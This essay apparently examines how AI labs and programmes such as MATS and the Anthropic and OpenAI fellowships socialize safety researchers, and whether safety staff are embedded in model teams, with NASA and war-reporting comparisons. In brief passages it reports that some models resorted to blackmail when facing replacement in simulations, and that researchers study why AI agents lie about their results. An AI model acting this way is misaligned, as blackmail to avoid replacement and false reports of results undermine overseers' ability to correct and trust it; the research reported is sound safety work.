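Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reports that nearly every resident who performs well gets a permanent offer, and that everyone who got one had accepted. The article doesn't give the share of residents who perform well, so the overall conversion rate can't be calculated from these figures. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* says only that "some" residents may be considered for permanent roles, depending on their performance and business needs.

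Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* takes people who are still studying for a degree. They work with a host team in a Google office at least four days a week. The programme covers AI research in general as well as safety.

### Fellowships run by the labs

The Anthropic Fellows Program deals only with safety. Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 people for March 2025, who would work for six months without becoming employees. By autumn 2026 it had taken more than 200 fellows and shortened the term to four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with a mentor. Fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper, and over 65 per cent have published.

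The mentors' ideas have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, but the results can be unflattering to the industry. In one project, fellows put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

OpenAI started a similar pilot on 14 September 2026. It gives its safety fellows mentors and a cohort of peers, and expects each of them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The fellows receive credits for using OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems.

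Fellows at both companies can work remotely or at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Anthropic also has a workspace in London.

### Independent programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit programme that has trained over 500 researchers since late 2021. According to MATS, a cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, many of them from the labs. In the stream listed on MATS's *Google DeepMind* page, fellows in London work with Victoria Krakovna of the company's safety team on questions such as why AI agents lie about their results.

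MATS fellows attend two or three seminars or workshops a week. Halfway through the program, MATS asks them for a report on their project's threat model (how the harm would come about) and theory of change (how the work would help prevent it). Fellows therefore learn early that explaining why their work reduces risk is part of the job, whereas a newcomer to a lab might never have to write that explanation down.

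Constellation runs the *Astra Fellowship*, in which fellows work at its Berkeley centre for five months and receive a stipend and a research budget, according to a listing on an effective altruism website.

For comparison, the table shows pay as a yearly rate, excluding housing and research budgets. The figure for the residency comes from Opportunity Desk (2025), a site that lists openings, and the figure for OpenAI's safety fellows comes from Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). The figure for Anthropic's fellows applies to the May and July 2026 cohorts. MATS pays $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and will pay $6,400 in winter 2027.

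| Programme | Length | People | Pay at a yearly rate | Later hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI residency | 6 months | About 30 a year | $220,000 | Not known, though OpenAI calls the rate high |
| Google DeepMind student researchers | 12 to 24 weeks | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | $200,000 | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 21 weeks | Not known | $200,000 | Too early to say |
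| MATS | 10 weeks (autumn), 12 weeks (winter) | About 120 per cohort | $60,000 to $77,000 | Not known for the labs |
| Astra | 5 months | Not known | $101,000 | Not known |

The labs' own fellows earn about the base salary of a safety engineer at Google DeepMind. Fellows who would lose that income after four months have a strong reason to want a permanent offer.

Anthropic's two figures don't show that its hiring rate has fallen. The figure of over 40 per cent, from an advert early in 2026, counted offers, while the later one counts people who joined and includes newer cohorts. Both could be true of the same fellows if one in eight of those offered a job declined it. The later figure implies that at most about 70 former fellows have joined, unless the true percentage is well above 35.

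MATS is harder to judge. In a 2026 notice on DMANET, a mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms, it states that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and elsewhere it gives roughly the same figure for alumni in general. Neither figure shows how many work at frontier labs. A 2025 survey of alumni had 123 respondents, and engaged and successful people were more likely to answer, according to an analysis of the survey.

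### Scores on the six dimensions

In the next table, "not known" means that nothing public settles the score. The column for lab fellowships covers Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

| Pair | Direct hire | OpenAI residency | Lab safety fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Individual: labs recruit for particular posts. | Individual: residents start at different times. | Collective: fellows join in cohorts. | Collective: about 120 fellows take part at once. |
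| Formal or informal | Probably informal: experienced recruits at OpenAI get less guidance than residents. | Informal: residents work on a team's live projects. | Mostly formal: fellows work apart from staff, but on real research. | Formal: seminars accompany the research, outside the labs. |
| Sequential or random | Not known. | Sequential: a starter project leads to a main one. | Sequential: Anthropic's fellows choose a project, match with a mentor and write it up. | Sequential: a report on the plan comes before the final results. |
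| Fixed or variable | Not known. | Fixed: the term is six months. | Fixed: fellows know the end date, though Anthropic may extend it. | Fixed: the dates are public. |
| Serial or disjunctive | Probably serial: many recruits join existing safety teams. | Serial: each resident has an experienced mentor. | Serial: the mentors are researchers at the lab. | Mostly serial: many mentors do the work that fellows hope to do. |
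| Investiture or divestiture | Investiture of skills: Google DeepMind wants no single "type". | Mixed: OpenAI values residents' training but wants them to leave their field. | Investiture of skills: Anthropic accepts physicists and mathematicians new to AI. | Not known. |

The lab fellowships are close to Jones's institutionalized bundle on all six dimensions, and MATS is close on the five that can be scored. On Jones's findings, fellows should tend to accept their role as they find it. Van Maanen and Schein's original predictions are less simple, because they link collective, formal and fixed programmes to content innovation. They would expect fellows to devise new methods without questioning what the methods are for. Most of the fellows' papers probably do this, but mentors proposed the projects, so the papers may not show how the fellows see their role.

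The residency is less structured, since residents arrive one at a time and learn on the job. But it uses serial, sequential and fixed tactics, which had the strongest links to a custodial orientation among the structured tactics in Jones's data. Averaging the six scores would place the residency near the middle and hide this pattern.

Direct hires are the hardest to classify. At company level, their entry seems to be individual and informal. It also seems to be serial, because they can learn from experienced people on their team, but how strongly serial is unclear. A recruit with a doctorate in AI who gets no dedicated mentor may learn mainly by overhearing colleagues, and if the lab has just created her team, there may be nobody to overhear. This is a real possibility because labs have reorganized their safety teams.

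### Learning a lab from outside it

The term "socialization tactics" normally refers to how an organization treats its own members. Anthropic's fellows are not employees, and in 2026 they worked mostly with public models and tools. OpenAI's safety fellows cannot use internal systems at all. A fellow can therefore learn a mentor's taste in research questions, but sees little of how the lab decides on a release or what happens to people who object.

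The shared workspace also weakens the lab's influence on its fellows. Constellation has over 300 visitors a week, and a fellow at one company may have lunch with a fellow at a rival. She can then compare explanations, as the recruit Omar did when he asked three people his questions. This comparison is limited, because people who spend their time at an AI safety centre already agree about a lot.

A lab fellowship is also a long job interview. Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in working there full-time, and tells them that strong performance may show they are a good fit. A fellow knows when the fellowship ends but not whether a job will follow, and her mentor's opinion presumably affects that decision. In that respect, her timetable is more variable than the score of "fixed" suggests.

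The fellowship also means that part of a researcher's socialization happens before she is hired. Sociologists call it anticipatory socialization when people take on the outlook of a group they hope to join. Someone who spent 12 weeks at MATS and four months as an Anthropic fellow would have had nearly seven months with mentors, some or all of them lab staff, before her first day as an employee. A study that, like Jones's, began on the first day of employment would miss much of her socialization and would treat views she picked up during those months as ones she held before any socialization.

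Anthropic's fellowship selects researchers as well as socializing them. The lab sees a fellow's work for months before deciding whether to make an offer, and she sees enough of her mentor to decide whether she wants to work there. If former fellows turn out to agree with the lab more than other recruits do, either selection or socialization could be the reason.

### Accounts of the first months

Hart Andrin, a former hedge-fund researcher, spoke alongside Hehir at OpenAI's information session. He had been through the residency and stayed on, though not in a safety post. He said software at OpenAI changed so fast that it often broke, and that he had learned to find whoever made the change and get them to explain it. He recommended having coffee with people on other teams. He also said colleagues outside his team assumed he was already a permanent employee.

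When asked how he had changed, Andrin said he had become more willing to try things and get them done, and that "this culture has a way of bringing that out of you". He attributed the change to seeing colleagues work this way and find it rewarding. Nicholson would call it personal development. Andrin also thought the big labs differed from universities in what counted as convincing evidence and which questions people asked. Sam learned something similar from Petra.

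This account is highly selective. OpenAI held the session to attract applicants, and the speaker had got the job and liked it. Hehir acknowledged that not every resident gets a permanent post, but no one who had left was there to describe their mentors.

Hehir also said that OpenAI designed the residency to avoid an "echo chamber" of people with conventional machine learning training, and that it had hired professional poker players. But she advised applicants to read about the company's mission, because many of the behavioural interviews come back to it. OpenAI therefore looks for more variety in what residents know than in what they think the work is for. Screening for commitment to the mission reduces the variety that made turnover useful in March's model, at least on the questions a critic would raise.

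Newcomers also hear directly from the labs' leaders. Lazarus reports that in the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers, Sam Altman wrote to staff that Meta's approach would cause "very deep cultural problems". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told them it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. A new recruit would have learned how the leadership regarded people who left for a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he addresses the whole company every two weeks and spends a third or more of his time on its culture. These accounts describe what leaders say and don't show how newcomers interpret it.

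Former employees can speak more freely, but they are also a selective group, since few of them publish accounts. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding products, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, shortly after leaving. When he joined a year earlier, he asked for the next quarter's plan and learned that there wasn't one. The company grew from about 1,000 people to over 3,000 while he was there, and by the time he left he had been there longer than about 70 per cent of them. Under those conditions, a new hire's mentor might have only a few months' more experience than she does, as at LINC, and serial socialization would be weaker than a list of mentors suggests.

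Surveying newcomers systematically would be better than relying on adverts and volunteers. None of the studies behind Jones's finding covers a frontier lab. Most are older than the labs, and the closest is King and Sethi's survey of information-systems workers in the 1990s. Anthropic's programme alone would now provide a sample twice the size of Jones's. Researchers could give fellows, including the majority who went to work elsewhere, his questionnaire and ask what they think of the lab's plans, both before the fellowship and a year after it.

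## Embedded safety staff or a separate safety organization

After hiring a safety researcher through a fellowship or an interview, a lab has to decide where in the company to place them. Embedding means placing safety staff inside the teams that build models, or under the same managers, instead of in a separate safety organization. Either can happen without the other, since a researcher can share a manager with the people who build models but rarely meet them, or work beside them every day and report to someone else.

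### The parts of embedding

A pharmacist on a hospital's cancer ward is a familiar example of a job that combines the two arrangements. The ward's doctors and nurses largely decide how she spends her day, but the chief pharmacist, who works elsewhere, writes her appraisal. The table compares her with two people who test AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Part | Fully embedded tester | Tester in a separate organization | Ward pharmacist |
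|---|---|---|---|
| Who she reports to | Head of a model team | Head of safety | Chief pharmacist |
| Who sets her tasks | Model team | Safety organization | Mostly the ward |
| Who judges her performance | Model team's managers | Safety managers | Chief pharmacist |
| Where she sits | With the model team | With other safety staff | On the ward |
| Who can stop a release | Model team's leaders | Head of safety, or only the lab's leadership | She can refuse to supply a drug |

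The last part is more about the company than the person. A lab could embed all its testers and still give an independent committee a veto over releases, or it could put them all in one department that can only give advice.

Seating and appraisal should affect a newcomer in different ways. Sam learned to blame the wording of questions because he sat with Petra and she explained the test results to him, so where he sits affects how he interprets events. Whoever writes his appraisal affects which of his interpretations he says aloud. A lab can change one without the other. OpenAI did something similar with outsiders in November 2026, when it announced assessors who would work inside the company but remain employed by other organizations, though Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes tight limits on whom they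 may talk to.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work more often, and more publicly, than its main competitors. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had its own leaders and research programme but depended on the rest of the company for computing power. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share.

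Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Aaron Holmes, a reporter at The Information, thought critics had good reason to doubt the new structure, partly because it seemed to concentrate power under Sam Altman. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would also lead the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced a few weeks later. In September 2024 OpenAI made it a board committee without Altman, with Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as chair.

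The Superalignment team lasted ten months. By the estimates of Capitano and colleagues, many of its recruits would still have been learning the job when it closed.

OpenAI later disbanded two smaller teams. In October 2024 it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Early in 2026 it moved the seven members of its mission alignment team to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Altman had announced that team in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 staff working on the safety of general AI, about 16 remained by August 2024.

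In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving and that Saachi Jain was taking over on an interim basis. Jain reports to Glaese, according to *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026). Mark Chen argued that safety work should be integrated with model development, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Jackson Chen, 2026).

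A dispute about the preparedness team followed a month later. OpenAI had created the team in 2023 to test whether its models could cause catastrophes. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also assigned the team to combine research, tests and forecasts into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), the explanation was streamlining.

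An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

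In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate kinds of risk, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Someone has to combine their findings, because a model might be acceptable on each risk considered alone and still be dangerous if its hacking skill made it easier to steal the information needed for a biological weapon. Constantin thinks that no single team now has the whole picture, while on OpenAI's account Jain should have it. An organization chart does not show whether anyone combines the findings.

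### What the merger changed

The July merger changed the reporting line. A preparedness researcher who objects to a release now has to convince her team leader, then Jain, and then Glaese, who is also responsible for the research that the release would showcase. No public information shows whether the researcher's tasks or desk changed, or who writes her appraisal. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the reorganization of the alignment teams was messy, so some of these questions may not have been settled inside the company either.

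The safety staff had no veto before the merger, and as far as outsiders can tell, the merger did not change who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

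However, they may have lost influence over the advice. The newsletter Obsolete reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who left the company in July 2026, the same month as the merger. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But deciding what is acceptable is a "holistic" judgment based on many kinds of evidence, so it matters a great deal who makes it. The framework lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. Within three months of its publication, one of these posts had an interim holder and newspapers disagreed about whether the other still had a team.

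### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published enough to fill in all five parts, but their documents show two other arrangements.

Anthropic's clearest example of separation is a team with a separate task. Evan Hubinger announced the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024. Its job was to find ways in which Anthropic's own methods for making models behave as intended could fail. The members are employees who work close to the researchers whose methods they attack, so they are embedded in most other respects. A newcomer who accepts her role there exactly as she finds it will spend her time criticizing the company's technical plans, but whether Anthropic should be building the models at all is outside the team's assignment.

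Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer that month. He was then responsible both for scientific progress and for checking that the company was being careful, much as Glaese is at OpenAI.

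Google DeepMind's arrangement is closer to a separate organization. In August 2024, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan described an AGI Safety and Alignment Team within a larger safety and alignment organization led by Dragan. The team was still recruiting under that name two years later. The larger organization also included a group that does safety training on current Gemini models, the company's main product. Safety researchers therefore had their own managers up to a senior level, while some of them did work needed to release the product. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, plans for dealing with a dangerous model go to corporate councils such as its AGI Safety Council, so here too the researchers who run the tests give advice and others decide.

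A newcomer to Dragan's organization would notice early that her boss's boss was also a safety researcher, and she could picture a career there. At OpenAI after the merger, she would notice that the job above head of safety is half about safety.

### The cases for each arrangement

A fault in a model leads to a change only if somebody notices it, objects, and persuades someone who can act. The chance that a safety researcher brings about a change is the chance that she notices the fault, times the chance that she then objects, times the chance that someone then acts. People who favour embedding safety staff mostly want to raise the chances of noticing and acting, while people who favour separation mostly want to raise the chance of objecting.

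The best argument for embedding safety staff begins with how early they can raise problems. Suppose Ines sits with the team that trains a model and hears in a planning meeting that the new training data will reward the model for finishing tasks by any means available. She can suggest a different reward that afternoon, when the change is easy to make. In a separate department, she would probably learn of the problem from test results months later, when fixing it means retraining the model or delaying the release, and the lab's leaders have many reasons to refuse. She would also have less credibility, because engineers listen to a colleague whose code they use. Many faults cannot be seen without technical skill and daily contact with the team. A separate department can also encourage everyone else to treat safety as somebody else's job.

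The argument for a separate safety organization starts with how Ines is appraised. If her manager's success depends on releasing the model in March, a finding that delays it until June is a nuisance to him. In a safety organization the same finding is an achievement, and she could be promoted for spending a year proving that a popular method does not work. She would also have colleagues doing the same job, who would notice if she began to let weak results through. A tester alone in a model team has no such colleagues, so her idea of a serious fault can drift unnoticed towards that of her teammates. Simulations by Fang and colleagues, in which groups with only a few outside links learned most, give the argument some theoretical support.

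Suppose, using invented figures, that an embedded researcher notices 80 per cent of faults and objects to 40 per cent of those, while a researcher in a separate organization notices 40 per cent and objects to 80 per cent of those. If someone acts on 70 per cent of objections in both cases, each arrangement corrects about 22 per cent of faults. A lab whose researchers noticed 80 per cent of faults and objected to 80 per cent of those would correct about 45 per cent. The ward pharmacist's arrangement tries to achieve this by placing her where she can notice faults and having someone outside the ward write her appraisal, so that she can object. It works only if noticing depends mainly on where people sit and objecting depends mainly on who judges them. Evidence from a space agency and a war bears on both conditions.

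### The Columbia accident

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, examined NASA's organization as well as the wing.

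The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety representatives had attended the meetings at which engineers and managers discussed the foam, but went along with the analysis instead of questioning it. The board attributed much of this to money. The safety staff who supported the shuttle depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, so they were poorly placed to advise it independently.

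After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission criticized NASA for having safety staff answer to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. NASA responded by creating a safety office at its headquarters. This changed the reporting line at the top, but the programmes still funded the safety staff at the space centres. Who pays for safety staff should therefore be added to the five parts in the table above. The Superalignment team's trouble getting computers is an example of this dependence at an AI lab, if Kahn's sources were right.

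Besides recommending more separation, the board complained that system safety engineering, the study of how failures in different parts combine, was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design. Its main organizational recommendation was an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Its funding and judgments would be independent of the shuttle programme, but its engineers would need to know the shuttle as well as the programme's own engineers did.

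In June 2006 NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, declined to approve the launch of Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, decided to launch anyway. They accepted his decision because the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle were damaged, and Discovery came back safely. Their independence allowed them to object, and to do so publicly, but not to stop the launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position, except that outsiders rarely learn when the leadership rejects its advice.

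This evidence has limits. The board studied one agency after a disaster, knowing the outcome, and compared it with a few organizations it admired, such as the United States Navy's nuclear reactor programme. It could not show that a differently funded safety office would have obtained the photographs. The board's strongest recommendation, an authority that owns technical requirements, is also the hardest to apply to AI, because the shuttle had thousands of written requirements, while testers at AI labs still disagree about what their tests measure. NASA also did not need to ask whether it should fly people into space at all. Moira's letters opposing the next model raise that kind of question, which would have been outside the scope of a launch review.

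### Reporters embedded with troops

The NASA case concerns who pays and who judges. The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides better evidence on the effect of where people work, because the Pentagon let several hundred journalists live and travel with military units. Like the ward pharmacist, these journalists worked in one organization and answered to another, since their newspapers and broadcasters still employed them, edited their work and decided on their careers.

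In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (2004), Michael Pfau and colleagues compared newspaper stories by embedded and non-embedded reporters from the opening days of the invasion of Iraq. They also compared coverage of the invasion with coverage of the 1991 Gulf War and the 2001 war in Afghanistan. Coders rated each story's tone towards the military and towards individual troops, and recorded whether it described single events or put them in a wider context. Embedded reporters wrote more favourably about both the military and its troops, and more often described single events without the wider context. In a 2005 study, Pfau's group found similar differences in television reports.

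If living with troops can make reporters less critical, even though their editors are thousands of miles away, a separate appraisal may not fully protect the judgment of a safety researcher who shares an office with a model team. The reporters' focus on single events is also worrying, because a researcher who sees each fault as it arises and helps to fix it may be slow to ask why there are so many.

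But the comparison does not isolate the effect of living with soldiers. Nobody assigned reporters at random, and those who wanted to travel with troops may already have liked the military more. They also wrote about different things. A story about a tired medic will be warmer than one about a press briefing, whoever writes it. In *Among the Troops* (2009), Andrew Lindner examined 742 articles by 156 print reporters from the first six weeks of the war. He found that embedded reporters relied heavily on soldiers as sources, while reporters stationed in Baghdad gave more attention to Iraqi civilians. Part of the difference in tone may therefore come from what each group could see. Reporters outside the units had blind spots too, so their coverage is not a neutral standard, and a more favourable story may have been more accurate.

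The pressures on embedded reporters were also different. They depended on the soldiers beside them to stay alive, and researchers at an AI lab don't depend on their colleagues that much. But the reporters stayed for weeks and then went home, while a safety researcher may work with the same team for years and own shares in the company. Readers and rival reporters could see the reporters' work, but most of what an embedded safety researcher writes never leaves the company.

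The studies also rated what reporters wrote about the soldiers, but not what the reporters thought of the invasion. A reporter could admire a tank crew and still believe the war was a mistake, just as a researcher can like everyone on a model team and still think the lab should not train the model.

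## Does embedded onboarding dampen challenge to strategy?

The argument that embedding makes safety researchers less likely to contest their lab's strategy has four premises.

1. Embedded safety hires learn their role mainly from the veterans of the team they join.
2. Learning a role from veterans (serial socialization) makes newcomers more custodial.
3. Newcomers who accept their job as they find it also come to accept the company's strategy.
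4. This effect comes on top of what selection, pay and new information would produce anyway.

The argument fails if any premise is false, though its conclusion may still be true for another reason, such as a manager who punishes critics. If the four premises were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 24 per cent.

### Who trains an embedded hire

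Embedded hires learn a good deal from the people around them. OpenAI's residents have mentors, and a tester who sits with a model team hears its view of every result. But labs have few veterans. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay that the blogger thezvi quotes, he wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees.

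Many safety hires also learned their trade elsewhere. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed describe their earlier careers. Tomek Korbak wrote a doctorate on aligning language models and worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misaligned AI. They are very unlikely to have got their ideas about what a safety researcher does mainly from their colleagues at OpenAI.

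A more serious problem is that serial socialization, strictly defined, requires a trainer from the same kind of role. If Ines is the only tester in a team of engineers who train models, she has experienced colleagues but no predecessor, so her entry is disjunctive. In a separate safety organization, experienced testers would train her, so her entry would be serial. On the strict definition, then, embedding should make her more innovative than separation would.

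The argument could still hold if newcomers pick up the outlook of whoever sits near them, as the embedded reporters in Iraq perhaps did. Jones's questionnaire is partly consistent with this, since its statement about training by experienced members doesn't specify those members' jobs. Nobody knows how much of his correlation depends on newcomers having a true predecessor.

### Embedded entry is also unstructured

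Even if Ines has a predecessor on the team, serial training is only one feature of her entry. She also joins alone (individual), learns on the job (informal), and probably has no date by which she will count as established (variable). Jones found that all three correlate with innovation. If her onboarding were one standard deviation more serial than average and one standard deviation less collective, formal and fixed, and the four tactics were independent, Jones's correlations would put her 0.57 standard deviations above average in innovation. The tactics overlap in practice, so the figure is rough, but if they were independent, the serial correlation would have to be about twice as strong to cancel the other three.

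Van Maanen and Schein originally linked two of her tactics (serial and variable) to a custodial orientation and two (individual and informal) to role innovation. Their version of the theory therefore doesn't settle whether embedding makes safety researchers less likely to challenge strategy, and the other version leans against that claim. Anyone who cites "the socialization literature" as proof of it is relying on only one of the six dimensions.

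A reasonable reply is that, as Epstein thought, the effect of individual and informal training on a newcomer depends on her colleagues. A model team that wants to release in March will probably admire a tester who finds faster tests and be less pleased with one who asks whether the model should exist. Ines could then score high on Jones's scale and still stop asking about the company's plans. But if so, it no longer matters whether she is custodial in her job, and the premise that newcomers take the same orientation toward strategy as toward their jobs has to be given up or replaced.

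### From the job to the strategy

None of the studies behind Jones's finding asked newcomers what they thought of their employer's strategy. Research on public employees comes closer, because it often measures political and policy opinions. *Organizational Socialization in Public Administration Research* (Moyson, Raaphorst and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 58 such studies, and a few suggest that people adopt an organization's broader outlook as they learn the work.

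Vicky Wilkins and Brian Williams found that new American police officers from racial minorities adhered to their department's values and practised racial profiling at least as much as their colleagues did, though they might have been expected to object the most. Julie Dolan found that men and women in the same federal department had more similar spending preferences than people of the same sex in different departments.

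Neither study shows that the organization changed anyone's mind. An officer could practise profiling while thinking it wrong, and people may choose departments whose spending they already favour. Studies of officials at the European Union's institutions found that many became European in their values but stayed attached to their own country's interests. A safety researcher might likewise adopt a lab's habits but keep the opinions of the research community she came from.

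The resignations in the autumn of 2026 show that some people at the labs accepted the work but rejected the strategy. The link between accepting the work and accepting the strategy is therefore at best a tendency of unknown strength, and it is the weakest of the four premises.

### Selection

Moyson and colleagues conclude that the effect of socialization on how alike employees become "should not be exaggerated", especially relative to attraction and selection. One study they reviewed attributed the similar political attitudes of American public officials more to the government's selection criteria than to socialization. Zachary Oberfield surveyed new police officers and welfare caseworkers over two years and found that their views before they started remained the strongest predictor of their views at the end.

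This is a strong objection, and it applies to the labs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni co-wrote a paper on monitoring AI systems' reasoning before any of them took their latest posts at OpenAI, and they were still arguing for its conclusions when they left.

However, Oberfield's result is compatible with dampening. Five recruits' concern about a lab's plans might score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10 on arrival, and 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 two years later. The first scores would predict the second perfectly, although every recruit had become less concerned. Selection would explain the differences between recruits, and something at the lab would explain the fall. According to the review, newcomers' motivation to serve the public similarly tends to decline after they start work.

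Many of the reviewed studies also measured socialization poorly. Of 33 articles that treated it as a cause or a result, 18 did not clearly explain how they measured it. Most of the others inferred socialization from similarity among an organization's members, which counts the effects of selection as socialization. Better measurement might well reduce the estimated effect further.

### Facts that outsiders lack

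Insiders may also change their minds because they see evidence the public doesn't, and from outside this would look the same as dampening.

But inside knowledge can also alarm people. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", some adding comments. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier, but now he gave instructions to Claude, the company's model, which ran the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, described the same change. Both gave it as a reason for wanting a way to slow down. If facts were driving opinions, some newcomers should become more worried and others less. Dampening would be a fair suspicion if nearly all of them moved towards the employer's plan, though the plan might simply be sound.

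### A staff letter that the employers endorsed

The statement appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research, but they did not ask for a slower pace now. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

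Most of this was not a challenge to strategy, although it looks like one, because a newcomer who agreed with Anthropic about everything would have signed the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both companies endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

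Some signatories did go further than their employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic also signed but didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, so the number of signatures doesn't reflect this difference.

thezvi quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These gaps cannot show that one lab's onboarding dampens dissent more than another's, because Anthropic hires more people who already worry about AI, and staff there could see their chief executive's name on the list. The list also does not show when signatories joined their lab or who sat with a model team.

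The 267 anonymous signatures, 24 per cent of the first day's total, are perhaps more informative. These people recorded their opinion but withheld their names, even though some of the industry's most senior executives had signed the same statement. Some may have disliked publicity or feared strangers on the internet, and others may have been unsure how a manager would react. Either way, they had kept their opinion, so if their challenge was dampened, it was not because they had changed their minds.

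### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and was not a safety hire. He was therefore deeply embedded in the work of building models. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested at six. Leaving therefore cost him money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe.

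In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he objected to where the race was leading. His complaint was therefore almost entirely about strategy, and he had spent three years doing the job central to that strategy.

Coxon also described his colleagues in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, Anthropic's staff share a justification for the strategy, which a newcomer could pick up in a few conversations with colleagues. She could equally have applied to Anthropic because she already believed it.

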